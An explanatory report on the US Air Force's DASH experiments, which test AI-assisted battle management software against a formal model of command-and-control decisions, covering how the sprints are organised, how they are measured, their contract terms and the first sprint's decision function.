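# The US Air Force DASH Experiments on AI-Assisted Battle Management

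## Battle management and the Air Force's model of its decisions

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of two-week experiments that the US Air Force began in April 2025. Software developers from companies and the military watch a crew direct a simulated fight, write a program to help with one kind of decision the crew makes, and then let the crew try it. Three sprints ran in 2025, and two more experiments followed in May and July 2026. The decisions come from a formal model of battle management that Air Force officers began to build in 2022.

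### What a battle manager does

Command and control, or C2, means deciding what forces should do and directing them as they do it. Battle management is the part of C2 that directs forces minute by minute during a fight, within a commander's intent. In the Air Force, a battle manager is usually an air battle manager, an officer who works at a console in a radar aircraft or a control centre on the ground. Brigadier General Daniel Clayton described the job in early 2024 at a *Fireside Chat*, a public talk at the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank. In his example, a battle manager looks at a screen, concludes that four aircraft need to take off from one place and eight from another, and gives the order.

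Battle managers receive a lot of information and have little time to use it. Briefing slides that accompanied the U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025) list written documents, chat messages, voice calls and a tactical picture (a live display of what is where) among the inputs. Elizabeth Frost, who leads the DASH work at the Air Force Research Laboratory, says in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that Air Force and Space Force members have to combine large amounts of data and rank possible actions under intense time pressure. Clayton asked his audience to imagine the first twelve hours of a war in the Pacific and guess how many planning and battle management decisions it would bring: hundreds, thousands or tens of thousands. The question was a thought experiment, not an estimate, but it conveys the scale that worries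 the Air Force.

Much of what a battle manager produces is courses of action, or COAs. A COA is a proposed plan that sets out which forces do what, when and with what support, to achieve an effect. An effect is a change in the state of something, such as a radar ceasing to work or a stranded crew reaching safety. Any unit, weapon or system that can produce a wanted effect is an effector, including jamming aircraft, rescue helicopters and supply ships as well as missiles. "Attack that launcher" becomes a course of action only when somebody has added the tanker, the jammer, the route in and out, and the timing. There are usually several ways to do this, with different risks and demands on resources.

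### Systems that move data and leave the deciding to people

The Air Force complains that its battle management equipment helps with almost everything except making the decision. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025), which invited companies to the first sprint, granted that new systems may speed up the transport and display of information but said they "still foist battle management decision-making on the humans". Seven months earlier, the laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024) had made the same point about courses of action. It said that building them took many people, who did almost all of the work themselves, using software that "merely presents information".

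The laboratory distinguishes decision support from decision advantage. Decision support means getting systems to work together, exchange information and display it well. Decision advantage requires software that helps to make the decision or makes part of it. The 2025 notice uses the Deputy Secretary of Defense's definition of decision advantage, the ability to make better and faster decisions than an opponent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Call 02 DASH* (2026), the invitation to the July 2026 sprint, cites a newer Pentagon plan that adds the word "consistently" and otherwise changes little. Because both definitions depend on how well and how quickly the opponent decides, a trial of one's own crews cannot measure decision advantage directly, but it can measure whether a crew with new software decides faster and better than a similar crew without it.

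The laboratory also holds that present systems suit low-intensity conflict, when there are few enough objects for a crew to keep up. It worries about the "pacing challenge", the Pentagon's phrase for China. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts the experiments, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* that there would be far more objects, targets and data to process against a near-equal enemy. This seems plausible, but these descriptions come from offices that want new software, and the notices do not support them with measurements of how the existing systems perform.

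### How a plan to connect sensors became a study of decisions

The programme behind DASH, the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), grew out of the search for a successor to JSTARS, a fleet of aircraft that carried a ground-watching radar and a crew of battle managers. It did not initially focus on decisions. The Air Force cancelled its plan to renew the JSTARS fleet, and ABMS then became much broader. Brigadier General Luke Cropsey, who ran the acquisition side, said at the Mitchell Institute event that the Air Force held large demonstrations called "on-ramps" between about 2018 and 2020, which he likened to an internet of things. He said ABMS then became a formal acquisition programme.

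The aim of ABMS throughout was to connect "every shooter to every sensor", a slogan given in AFCEA's *Air Force Pursues ABMS Modeling Effort*. In Airman Magazine's *Valenzia*, General Charles Q. Brown, then the Air Force's chief of staff, counted it as a success that ABMS could collect, process and share data from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The programme was also the Air Force's part of Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a wider Pentagon effort to link the sensors, weapons and headquarters of all the services. That effort is now called CJADC2, with "Combined" added to the name to include allies. Each service had built its own networks, which were generally incompatible, as the National Academies' *Advanced Battle Management System* (2022) explains.

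The same National Academies study found confusion about what ABMS was, since the name covered both a concept and an effort to field equipment. Cropsey later said that it had come to mean at least five different things. (The Air Force has since kept "ABMS" as a budget label and uses "DAF Battle Network" for the connected systems themselves.)

The direction changed in January 2022, when Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, told the ABMS Cross-Functional Team to give him specific, measurable improvements to command and control. The team, an Air Force and Space Force group that now leads DASH, first needed to know what it was measuring. According to Clayton, its members read the literature, asked industry what people meant by command and control, and found that the official dictionary defined it but the services practised it in vastly different ways. In June 2022, the generals in charge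 of ABMS were suggesting that better processes and culture might matter more to its success than any new technology, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

FedScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management to underpin requirements*, from 2022, gives the fullest account of the reasoning. Companies had shown the Air Force sophisticated tools, but officials thought the demonstrations relied on flawed or outdated accounts of how battle management should work. Commanders who used the tools might therefore make bad decisions faster. Brigadier General Jeffrey Valenzia, who led the team at the time, said that no technology would change the outcome for people who did not understand how a decision is made.

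Speeding up a process does not remove its errors, and the Air Force had no standard for finding them. Analysts who had watched command and control at its Pacific and European headquarters could describe what people did there but could not tell whether they did it well. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who led the modelling work, concluded that a description of present practice (the "as is") and a picture of the future system (the "to be") were not enough. He cited the remark, often credited to Henry Ford, that customers would have asked for faster horses. Between the two he wanted a "must do": the decisions that battle management has to include, whoever makes them and with whatever equipment.

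The general point seems sound, though the officials did not tell FedScoop which demonstrations had been flawed or how. If the new model leaves out an important decision or puts a boundary in the wrong place, software written to fit it will have the same defect as the tools the officials criticised. Valenzia in effect accepted this when he said of the model, "We have to prove it still."

### The Transformational Model

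The team built the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which breaks command and control into separate decisions. They used model-based systems engineering, in which engineers describe a system with formal, linked diagrams instead of long documents, so that everyone can see each part's inputs and outputs. The team began with battle management, which Clayton thought was probably the most complicated area. They asked industry to comment on a draft in November 2022, according to Intelligence Community News' *USAF posts TM-BM RFI*. A draft covering planning followed in September 2023.

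The planning draft came with the U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) Transformational Model* (2023), which criticizes the usual diagrams for showing battle management as "opaque activities" with little inside them, or as one-off processes that cannot scale. The new model had to give all the services one precise, shared definition and let them sort systems by function. It also had to supply requirements and measures so that the Air Force could compare two designs on the same scenario. These requirements and measures matter most for DASH, because once a decision has a defined input and output, an experimenter can measure how often a crew makes it, how long the crew takes and how often the decision is wrong.

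In its present form the model has 52 decision functions in four areas. The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model*, issued for the second sprint, came with a guide to all 52, with an example for each. Roughly, the areas divide as follows:

- Battle analysis means examining data to establish what the situation really is.
- Battle planning means preparing plans that allow for several possible futures.
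- Battle command includes recognising the opportunities that matter.
- Battle management means directing actions while events are in disorder.

The laboratory's notices list only three areas: command, planning and battle management. The guide probably includes analysis as a fourth because it covers intelligence as well as command and control, and analysis is largely intelligence work. The model has also grown. In early 2024 Clayton described 25 functions, 12 for planning and 13 for battle management, while the total of 52 also includes command and analysis. Battle management has had 13 functions since 2022.

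Press accounts and public notices name nine of those thirteen. The sprints have tested four: Perceive Actionable Entity, Match Effectors, Generate Battle Courses of Action, and Posture and Sustain Assets. FedScoop and AFCEA together add five more: parse orders and plans, search domain, apply priorities, improve situational understanding, and facilitate coordination and collaboration. The last of these was also the subject of an early call to industry, the U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI): Transformational Model* (2023). These sources do not name the other four.

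The laboratory makes a strong claim for the thirteen. It describes them as "distinct and orthogonal", meaning that they do not overlap, and as a comprehensive set that holds for any period, place, organisation or doctrine. The team deduced them, according to the 2025 notice, from five assumptions about the setting of a fight:

- no two things are in the same state at the same time;
- forces are spread unevenly;
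- the situation changes over time;
- information is incomplete and uncertain;
- missions are difficult and resources are limited.

These assumptions are reasonable, but they are also true of a fishing fleet or a hospital, and it is difficult to see how they alone could yield exactly thirteen functions. The designers' choices must also have shaped the list. According to AFCEA, the group made deliberate modelling choices to fit the model to battle management and removed whatever it judged to belong to the supporting infrastructure. The model can still be useful, and Clayton himself quoted the saying that all models are wrong and some are useful. But the list of thirteen is better treated as a working hypothesis than as a result proved from these assumptions.

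DefenseScoop describes each function as flowing into the next until together they make up the whole timeline of battle management. The notices show how three of them connect. Perceive Actionable Entity produces a stream of "BattleEffects", each of which specifies an object, a desired change in its state, a time window and any limits such as rules of engagement. Match Effectors pairs these effects with the means of achieving them, and Generate Battle Courses of Action builds plans from those pairs. Because the first output is a stream, the sequence presumably has to run repeatedly as the fight changes.

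This structure also suits software development, because a company can write a microservice for a single function without having to understand the whole of air warfare. A microservice is a small program that does one job and exchanges data with others through a defined interface. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Cross-Functional Team, told DefenseScoop that developers could grasp the requirements of a function and design a tool for it within a week. The model also lets units assign the thirteen functions to whichever organisations suit their mission, which is much of its appeal for a force that expects to spread its crews over many small bases.

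### Four decisions about one ship

To see how the four tested functions divide the work, suppose that a Navy ship has lost power and is drifting towards waters where hostile ships and aircraft operate. The battle management crew must respond while the rest of the fight goes on.

| Decision function | What the crew decides | The question about the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive Actionable Entity | Which actions on an object are possible, desirable and permitted, and for how long | What can be done for the ship, what do the rules allow, and how much time is left? |
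| Match Effectors | Which units or systems could achieve a given effect, in order of preference | Which tugs, escorts, fighters, jammers or helicopters could help, and which are the best choices? |
| Generate Battle Courses of Action | How the chosen effectors and their support should act, step by step, and where they should end up | Who goes when, by which route, with what fuel and protection, and where does each finish? |
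| Posture and Sustain Assets | Where to place forces and how to keep them supplied and ready | With aircraft and fuel committed to the ship, where should everything else be in case the enemy strikes elsewhere? |

The laboratory's 2025 notice defines Perceive Actionable Entity more broadly than some press descriptions do. DefenseScoop describes the function as determining whether an object should become a target, but the notice also covers things to rescue, refuel or resupply, so a friendly ship is a fair example. The battle management crew may want several effects at once (keep hostile aircraft away, get the sailors off, save the hull), and the function includes identifying conflicts among them.

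The Air Force's text on BidNet Direct, a procurement site, calls for Match Effectors to produce a ranking in which some options may have no clear order between them. For instance, a tug and a helicopter serve different purposes, so there may be no sensible way to rank one above the other. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), for the third sprint, states that Generate Battle Courses of Action starts from this output. This step then adds supporting effects, such as jamming a coastal radar so that the tug can get through.

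Posture and Sustain Assets concerns the condition of the whole force more than any single task. A good plan to save the ship, for example, could still be a poor decision if it leaves an airfield without fighters. The 2026 call divides Posture and Sustain Assets into finding gaps, weighing trade-offs and assessing the enemy's possible counter-moves. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL Solicitation* (2026) asks for software that improves both the positioning and readiness of assets.

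### What the Air Force wants from the model

Zall has described the purpose as adding science to what officers had long regarded as an art. In Brown's official article, *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, he grants that war has no mathematical solution but objects that calling battle management an art tends to end the conversation. Breaking the work into parts should show which tasks suit a machine and which need a person. He told DefenseScoop that he pictures the result as a crew using its normal tools while a set of services, mostly in the background, supplies options and offsets human biases.

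The official texts are less clear about the limits of the machine's role. Brown writes that programs make recommendations and people make the final decisions, but the same article describes machines taking on decision-making roles in some areas. The laboratory's definition of decision advantage covers both software that assists with decisions and software that automates them. These could be very different arrangements in a fight with thousands of decisions a day. The model is compatible with either because it describes the decisions a human-machine team must make without specifying which member makes them.

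The team began testing the model well before DASH. It planned a first baseline event for Match Effectors in December 2022 at the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, the Air Force's battle laboratory in Nevada. Clayton reported that a crew tried new software for the same function in December 2023, compared with a baseline from the previous summer, and that it did "move the needle". He estimated at the time that 24 more functions remained to be validated. In September 2024 the research laboratory ran a one-week sprint on Generate Battle Courses of Action, with three days for companies to refine their software and two for operators to use it. Brown's article calls the early results promising but gives no figures for them.

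In the summer of 2025, with the first DASH finished and the second under way, Zall told DefenseScoop that he was not sure the model had transformed the modernisation of command and control. In his view, the experiments had shown that using modern computing for battle management was technically feasible. He compared the model to a scientific theory that predicts which decisions will arise in a complex fight and so gives the experimenters something to test.

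## How the sprints are organised and who takes part

Three Air Force organisations test the Transformational Model. The ABMS Cross-Functional Team leads the work. The Air Force Research Laboratory hires the companies and measures how the crews perform. The Shadow Operations Center-Nellis (ShOC-N) provides the rooms, the simulation and the scenarios.

### Who does what

Colonel Christopher Cannon led the Cross-Functional Team during the first sprint, and Ohlund has led it since the summer of 2025. The team uses what it learns to write requirements for future command-and-control software. It no longer always leads the sprints alone, as Edwards (2026) reports in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* that the research laboratory jointly led the July 2026 sprint.

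A laboratory contracting office at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio publishes the calls for proposals. The laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing, which studies how people work with machines, does much of the measuring. At the second sprint it collected data on the operators' performance, workload and use of the software, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). (The Pentagon began to use the name Department of War in September 2025.) For the July 2026 sprint, the laboratory's Information and Spectrum Warfare Directorate wrote software that scored each run as it happened.

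ShOC-N belongs to the 805th Combat Training Squadron. At the first sprint, its staff wrote the combat scenario, ran the simulation, instructed the operators and arranged the final briefings for senior officials (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). The writers of the July 2026 scenarios had more than fifty years of combined command-and-control experience.

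The squadron writes the test and also enters a team of its own programmers. The official accounts do not explain how it keeps these programmers apart from its scenario writers. This matters less because the Air Force does not publish a ranking of the teams.

Deb Henley, a public affairs writer for the 505th Command and Control Wing, wrote the official accounts of four of the five experiments. Her accounts are a good source for units and procedures, but they exist to present the work favourably. Two trade publications provide some outside reporting. A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of the second sprint, and Breaking Defense questioned Ohlund about the third.

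### The five experiments

The Air Force calls the 2025 sprints DASH 1, DASH 2 and DASH 3. The May 2026 event is called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH) because it combined the three functions from 2025.

| Experiment | Date | Decision function | Development teams | Nations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | April 2025 | Perceive Actionable Entity | 5 (4 industry, 1 ShOC-N) | US and Canada |
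| DASH 2 | 21 July to 1 August 2025 (planned dates) | Match Effectors | 7 (6 industry, 1 military) | US; no allied operators named |
| DASH 3 | September 2025 | Generate Battle Courses of Action | 7 (6 industry, 1 ShOC-N) | US, Canada and UK |
| MASH | 4 to 15 May 2026 (planned dates) | The three functions above, combined | 7 (6 industry, 1 ShOC-N) | US; four allied nations observed |
| July 2026 sprint | 13 to 23 July 2026 (planned dates) | Posture and Sustain Assets | Not published | US; no allied operators named |

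The entry for July 2026 is partly inferred. The official account, which the Air Force released on 8 September, gives neither the sprint's dates nor the function's name. The caption of an official photograph by Henley dates the event to 13 May, during MASH. But the photograph's file number begins with 260723, and these numbers normally start with the year, month and day, which suggests 23 July, the last day on the laboratory's schedule. Ohlund's description of the event, in which crews had to be proactive and weigh trade-offs, also fits the call for software to position and sustain forces.

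In 2025 ShOC-N expected to hold four wargames in 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). By early September 2026 the Air Force had described two, so either the wargames or the reporting on them is behind schedule.

### From the call to the first day

In May 2025, after DASH 1, the laboratory published a broad agency announcement, a standing invitation to propose research under which the agency issues a separate call for each project. HigherGov's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2025) reproduces the invitation, which stays open until May 2028. Companies applying to join a DASH event must show that they understand the decision function, describe their product and explain how far it would meet the technical requirements. They must also include a short, unclassified story about a military situation that requires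 somebody to make the decision. The story should help to screen out firms that can write software but do not understand what a battle manager does.

The laboratory usually holds an online "Ask Me Anything" session before it chooses the teams. It limits the number of teams because space and money are short. For DASH 2, it asked for proposals by 13 June 2025, a little over five weeks before the planned start. According to a listing site's summary of the Air Force Research Laboratory documents, contractors' staff also had to pass background checks and take training in operations security, which means avoiding the accidental disclosure of useful details.

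The 2025 events were so close together that their planning overlapped. The Air Force Research Laboratory published its call for DASH 3 on 11 July 2025, ten days before DASH 2 was due to begin, so the original call could not draw on anything the developers or crews learned in DASH 2. The laboratory updated the call on 7 August, one day before proposals were due, and the organisers could still change the scenario and the coaching before September.

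MASH gave companies much less time to apply. The Department of Defense's *CALL 01 MASH* (2026) appeared on 10 March with a deadline of 14 March. The laboratory planned to tell the winners by 24 March, and the event was to start on 4 May. MASH brought together software services from the first three sprints, according to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026). Earlier participants therefore presumably had an advantage, especially with only four days to write a proposal. The Air Force has not disclosed how many of them returned.

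Companies could apply for the July 2026 sprint from 20 May to 5 June, after the Air Force Research Laboratory extended the deadline by two days. According to a summary of the laboratory's question log, the main contractor had to be a US entity and companies had to bring their own computers. The laboratory also required a self-assessment at the lowest level of the Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme for contractors. A separate security review checks senior staff for undue foreign influence, such as participation in a foreign government's talent programme.

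One industry team at DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that the government would get better solutions if it released the data files along with the call for proposals. Each team had struggled to convert data from different sources into a common format and had solved the problem in its own way. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the crews and the developers' software received the same package of roughly twenty pages before DASH 3. The package ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance.

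### Two weeks in Las Vegas

The sprints take place in Las Vegas, where ShOC-N has an unclassified office called the Howard Hughes Operations Center, or H2O. The operators come from operational units, including the Georgia Air National Guard and the squadrons that crew radar aircraft. Their experience varies, and one DASH 3 participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training who had not worked with electronic warfare.

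Space Force members, called Guardians, joined the crews in 2026. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that MASH was the first ShOC-N experiment in which another US military service took an active part. Two months later, a Guardian led the operational crew. Including Guardians lets the organisers test the Transformational Model's assumption that the same decisions arise in space operations as in air operations.

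A sprint begins with a baseline run, in which a crew fights the simulated battle with its existing tools and training while the developers watch. Assessors compare later results with this run, and the developers see where the crew loses time or overlooks something.

The developers then write or adapt their software over several days, with operators nearby. At DASH 1 the organisers did not prescribe how the tools should look or present information, so one team could produce a simple list and another an elaborate display. At DASH 2 each company repeatedly tried its code in 45-minute simulations, which the Air Force calls "vulnerabilities" or VULs. Developers often sat beside the battle managers, and some took the operator's place and worked through the scenario while airmen explained the problem.

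This contact seems to be the most distinctive part of the method. Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager at DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that the companies had learned from the feedback to speak the crews' language, so the software fitted into the crews' normal work. Frost reported that developers at MASH also made changes quickly and that the crews submitted more and better courses of action in the second week. But operators who help to shape a tool also become familiar with it, so the final trials do not show how a crew would manage when using the software for the first time.

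In the last stage, the crew uses the new software in scenarios that are similar to the baseline but not identical. If the organisers repeated the original scenario, the crew could rely on remembering what had happened and what had worked. But changing it too much might make one version easier than the other, so the comparison would be unfair.

The scenarios were designed to put the crew under pressure. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that he did not want operators "just sitting there waiting to solve a problem", and DASH 3 gave them an hour to deal with problems outside their normal training. In July 2026 the rules of engagement changed during the fight. Weather has been harder to include because of the limits of the simulation, so staff introduced it by hand through "white carding", telling the crew, for example, that an airfield had closed or that aircraft would be late.

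Until recently, the assessors needed time after a run to analyse the results. In July 2026 the laboratory's scoring software displayed measurements from the baseline and assisted runs in real time, so developers and operators could see immediately whether a change had helped. This is useful in a sprint with only a few days for revisions. It also lets teams tune their software to the score, so high scores have to reflect the behaviour the Air Force wants in combat.

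### Five questions for a human-machine team

The laboratory's call for DASH 3 sets out the questions that the experiment had to answer:

- How many opportunities for a decision does the human-machine team recognise, and how many does it miss?
- How quickly can it decide?
- How accurate or free of error are its decisions?
- How confident is the operator in the team's solution?
- Which technical properties does the software need, in addition to what it must do?

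Counting missed opportunities requires a list of all the opportunities in the scenario, including those nobody noticed. Suppose a scenario contains 20 moments when the crew should make a decision, and the crew recognises 14 of them. It has missed six, and its recognition rate, which statisticians call sensitivity, is 70 percent.

A listing site's summary of the DASH 2 documents includes sensitivity and specificity among the capabilities required for decision advantage. Specificity is the share of cases needing no action that the team correctly leaves alone. The five questions for DASH 3 do not include a separate count of false alarms, although the assessors could treat them as errors. False alarms matter to a busy crew because software could catch every real opportunity by flagging almost everything, leaving the operator to sort through the results.

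Speed and accuracy also mean little without the recognition rate, because a crew that handled only the easy problems could appear quick and accurate while leaving the difficult ones unanswered. Confidence is valuable when the software is right, but an operator who trusts a bad plan may be worse off than one who doubts it. The laboratory would need to compare confidence with accuracy for each decision to find out whether operators' trust was justified.

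The last question is about what the Air Force should buy. A requirement might specify which data the software must accept or how it must exchange results with other programs. The laboratory planned to assess these properties by looking at how fast, correct and complete the team's decisions were, and at the users' experience.

The measures have stayed broadly the same across the series. According to Raft, a Virginia software company that took part in a DASH event, the Air Force's criteria are speed, accuracy, completeness and operator confidence. The Department of War lists speed, quantity and quality for DASH 2. The questions for DASH 3 are about the person and the software together, though some published figures cover only the software's output.

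### What companies receive and what they give up

The awards are small. For the July 2026 sprint, the Air Force Research Laboratory offered at most $36,000 per award and expected to spend about $216,000 in total, according to summaries of the call on three procurement sites. That would pay for six awards at the maximum amount, and six industry teams took part in each of the three preceding experiments. The Air Force has not announced how many awards it made.

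The laboratory expected to use firm fixed-price contracts, which pay a company an agreed sum whatever the work costs. A payment of $36,000 could cover a few engineers' time and travel for two weeks, but hardly the development of a battle management product. Companies presumably take part for other reasons. Henley mentions that a sprint gives them an early view of the Air Force's future requirements and practice in meeting them. They also spend two weeks with the people who would use their product, which is difficult for a small firm to arrange by itself.

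The laboratory's objectives, according to a summary, are to judge whether a tool is relevant, whether it helps the human-machine team and how well it fits the Transformational Model. The contract documents provide for scientific and technical reports on methods, results and implications for further research. The July 2026 payment does not buy finished software, so a company can do well at a sprint and leave without an order for its product.

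The intellectual property terms appear to have changed between 2025 and 2026. According to the Department of War's account of DASH 2, companies kept their intellectual property rights while the Air Force learned about integration and requirements. Before that sprint, ExecutiveGov's *DAF Issues RFP for Human-Machine Teaming Decision Advantage Sprint* had described the promise as covering only teams the government selected to continue after the experiment. In the July 2026 call, the government seeks unlimited rights in non-commercial technical data and software.

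These terms can be compatible, because a company can own the copyright in software even when the government has "unlimited rights" to it. Under US defence procurement rules, those rights allow the government to use, change, copy and disclose the software for any purpose and to let others do the same. But ownership would be worth much less to the company if the government could give the code to a competitor to improve.

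The word "non-commercial" limits the request. A company that brings a product it already sells to the public would normally provide it under its usual commercial licence. Unlimited rights are more likely to apply to code that the government pays a company to write for the sprint. The summaries also describe these rights as "desired", which suggests that companies might be able to negotiate. The rights that companies actually gave up depend on the contracts they signed.

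There are reasonable arguments for both approaches. Companies are more likely to bring their best work if they keep control of it, especially for $36,000. But the Air Force wants to be able to replace one firm's microservice with another's, and broad rights to the code would make it less dependent on the original supplier. It already owns the orchestrator, the laboratory's software for connecting the tools, so it could also do this by controlling the connections, without taking rights to each company's code.

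### Which companies took part

The Air Force has kept most of the companies' names out of its public accounts. It asked DefenseScoop not to identify the six firms at DASH 2, and Breaking Defense noted that the official report on DASH 3 did not name the participants. The accounts of MASH and the July 2026 sprint refer only to industry teams or software developers.

Raft is the only company that has publicly confirmed taking part. It announced that it had demonstrated StarSage, a battle management system built from AI agents, and [R] AIMS, a platform for combining data and AI models, at a DASH event in the H2O centre. *Raft demos StarSage and [R] AIMS*, in Intelligence Community News, dates the announcement to 29 April. Raft's software produced "BattleEffects", the output that the laboratory wanted from DASH 1. Given the date and the output, Raft was almost certainly one of the four industry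 teams at that sprint.

The first four experiments had 22 industry places in total, four at DASH 1 and six at each of the others. Raft filled one. The companies that filled the other 21 are unconfirmed, and a single company may have filled several. The public record therefore doesn't show whether the series has drawn in many new suppliers or mostly brought back the same few.

Because the company behind the best tool at DASH 3 is anonymous, outsiders cannot look up its product or find out whether the Air Force later bought it. The company could be a start-up or a large defence contractor, and its software might use a language model, a conventional planning algorithm or both. The July 2026 contract terms also provide some control over announcements by requiring contractors to acknowledge the laboratory's sponsorship and submit any public statement ten days before they plan to release it.

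### Allied crews and unclassified work

Royal Canadian Air Force battle managers worked with US crews and developers at DASH 1. Canadian and British operators took part in DASH 3, where one of the Canadians, Captain Dennis Williams, described the simulated combat as coalition-led. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes cooperation with allies as a feature of the whole 2025 series, but the accounts of DASH 2 do not identify any allied operators. Four allied nations, which the Air Force has not named, sent observers to MASH, but observers do not test the software as crew members do.

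The organisers keep the work unclassified partly so that allies can join. Finney, then ShOC-N's commander, called this an intentionally low barrier to entry. At a classified event, the organisers would have to decide which information each country could see and give each one suitable network access. An unclassified scenario avoids much of this work.

Using an unclassified system also makes a two-week software sprint feasible. New software can need months of security certification before it may run on a classified command-and-control network, according to Breaking Defense. On an unclassified system, developers can change their code in the morning and try it with a crew later that day. Although the work is unclassified, foreign companies face restrictions. In July 2026 the main contractor had to be a US entity, and contractors' employees who needed access to Air Force bases or networks had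 to be US citizens unless the contracting officer granted a waiver.

Because the work was unclassified, crews at DASH 3 used approximate figures for weapons and other equipment instead of the real performance data they know from their jobs. A battle manager who had learned a missile's range over several years, for example, had to set that knowledge aside and use a number from a spreadsheet.

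## DASH 1, April 2025: deciding what can be done about an object

The first sprint tested software for Perceive Actionable Entity (PAE), the decision function in which a crew works out what it could usefully do about an object. In the model, an "entity" is anything the crew might act on, such as an aircraft, a radar or a group of survivors in a life raft. The function starts once the crew knows something about the entity and ends when the crew has identified one or more effects it could try to achieve.

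### Possible, permissible and desirable

The Air Force Research Laboratory wants PAE to find actions that are possible, permissible and desirable. An action is possible if distance, weather and the available forces allow it. It is permissible if it complies with the law, the crew's orders and the rules of engagement, which set out when and how the military may use force. It is desirable if it would help carry out the commander's intent.

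An action can pass two of these tests and fail the third. For example, a crew might be able and permitted to destroy an enemy radar, but friendly forces might gain more from listening to it than from destroying it.

Desirable effects can also conflict. For instance, a crew that wants to destroy a bridge to stop an enemy column should know whether its own side plans to use the bridge the next day.

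Each resulting BattleEffect has a time window but does not name the unit that will do the job. The crew chooses the unit in the next step, Match Effectors, so a mistake in PAE can lead to a bad choice there. For example, if the software makes a time window an hour too long, the crew may choose a unit that arrives too late.

The two functions are less distinct than they appear in the model. To judge whether a rescue is possible, a crew needs some idea of which helicopters are within reach, yet finding a suitable helicopter is the job of Match Effectors. The laboratory's notice does not specify how much information about the available forces a PAE tool should have.

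Many of the judgements are easy, but their number makes the work difficult. Suppose a crew is following 30 objects, could take four actions on each, and has to apply three tests to each action. That makes 360 judgements, and the crew has to repeat many of them as objects move, fuel runs down and orders change. Software is well suited to this repetitive checking if it has the right information about the objects and the rules.

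### Working through the drifting ship

The Navy ship that has lost power shows how rules and time remove options. The details are invented. At noon, the ship is 12 nautical miles from an area that hostile missiles can reach and is drifting towards it at 2 knots, so it will arrive at 18:00. The ship needs a spare part that its engineers would take four hours to fit. A hostile patrol boat is watching from a distance.

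The rules of engagement forbid friendly ships and aircraft from entering the missile area. They also forbid the crew from attacking the patrol boat unless it attacks or clearly prepares to attack.

| Effect | Possible? | Permissible? | Desirable? | Time window at noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel the ship so that it can sail away | No, because the engines need a part | Yes | Yes | None |
| Restore the ship's power | Yes, with the spare part | Yes | Yes | The part must arrive by 14:00 |
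| Tow the ship away | Yes | Yes | Yes | The tow must begin before 18:00 |
| Take the sailors off | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the ship is likely to be lost | The rescue must finish before 18:00 |
| Disable the patrol boat | Yes | No, unless it attacks or prepares to | Yes, if it threatens the ship | None yet |

At noon the crew can choose to repair the ship, tow it or evacuate the sailors. After 14:00 the engineers can no longer finish the repair in time unless something slows the drift. After 18:00 a tug could still reach the ship and a helicopter could still lift the sailors off, but the rules of engagement forbid both from entering the area. The crew would need a senior commander to change the rules.

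The list can also grow. If the patrol boat opens fire at 16:00, attacking it becomes permissible, so the software has to keep its output up to date.

Two of the remaining options conflict. A tug needs sailors on the ship's deck to secure the line, so evacuating everyone early would make the tow much harder. Good software would flag this, but a person still has to weigh the danger to the sailors against the value of the ship.

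For the tow, the BattleEffect would include the ship's identity, the change from drifting to being under tow, a window from noon to 18:00 and the rule that no friendly unit may cross into the missile area. From this, the crew can work out in the next step that a tug five hours away must leave before 13:00.

### Five teams and six days of coding

The Air Force Research Laboratory planned DASH 1 for 31 March to 11 April 2025. The four industry teams and the ShOC-N team worked at the unclassified H2O centre in Las Vegas with air battle managers from Canada and from the US active-duty, National Guard and reserve forces. Each company could send at most four people.

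The schedule put instruction and the unaided baseline run on the first day. The developers then had from 1 to 4 April to write software, with an optional practice run on 7 April and more coding that day and the next. The final runs were due from 8 to 10 April. The teams therefore had at most six working days between watching the crew and finishing their tools. With three days for the final runs, each of the five teams would have a little over half a day if they took turns.

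Cannon, who led the Cross-Functional Team at the time, later described the tools as the product of a week's coding, but at least one company probably built on software it already had. Raft said its data-fusion and AI software was already in use in several defence programmes. A listing site's summary of the Air Force Research Laboratory question session also indicates that teams could bring existing software. The sprint therefore partly tested how quickly companies could adapt their software to a new decision function.

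The organisers specified the output, BattleEffects, and let the developers choose the method. Ohlund said of the series in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that the organisers taught companies about the Transformational Model, its requirements and the expected outputs, and that everything in between was "totally up to industry". For example, one team could write fixed rules for each type of object while another used a language model to read messages. The assessors could still compare their answers because every team produced the same type of output.

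Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the team also wanted to find out whether the model and its requirements were valid. If companies could build something useful from the definition of PAE, the definition was clear enough to work with, though it might still divide the work in the wrong place.

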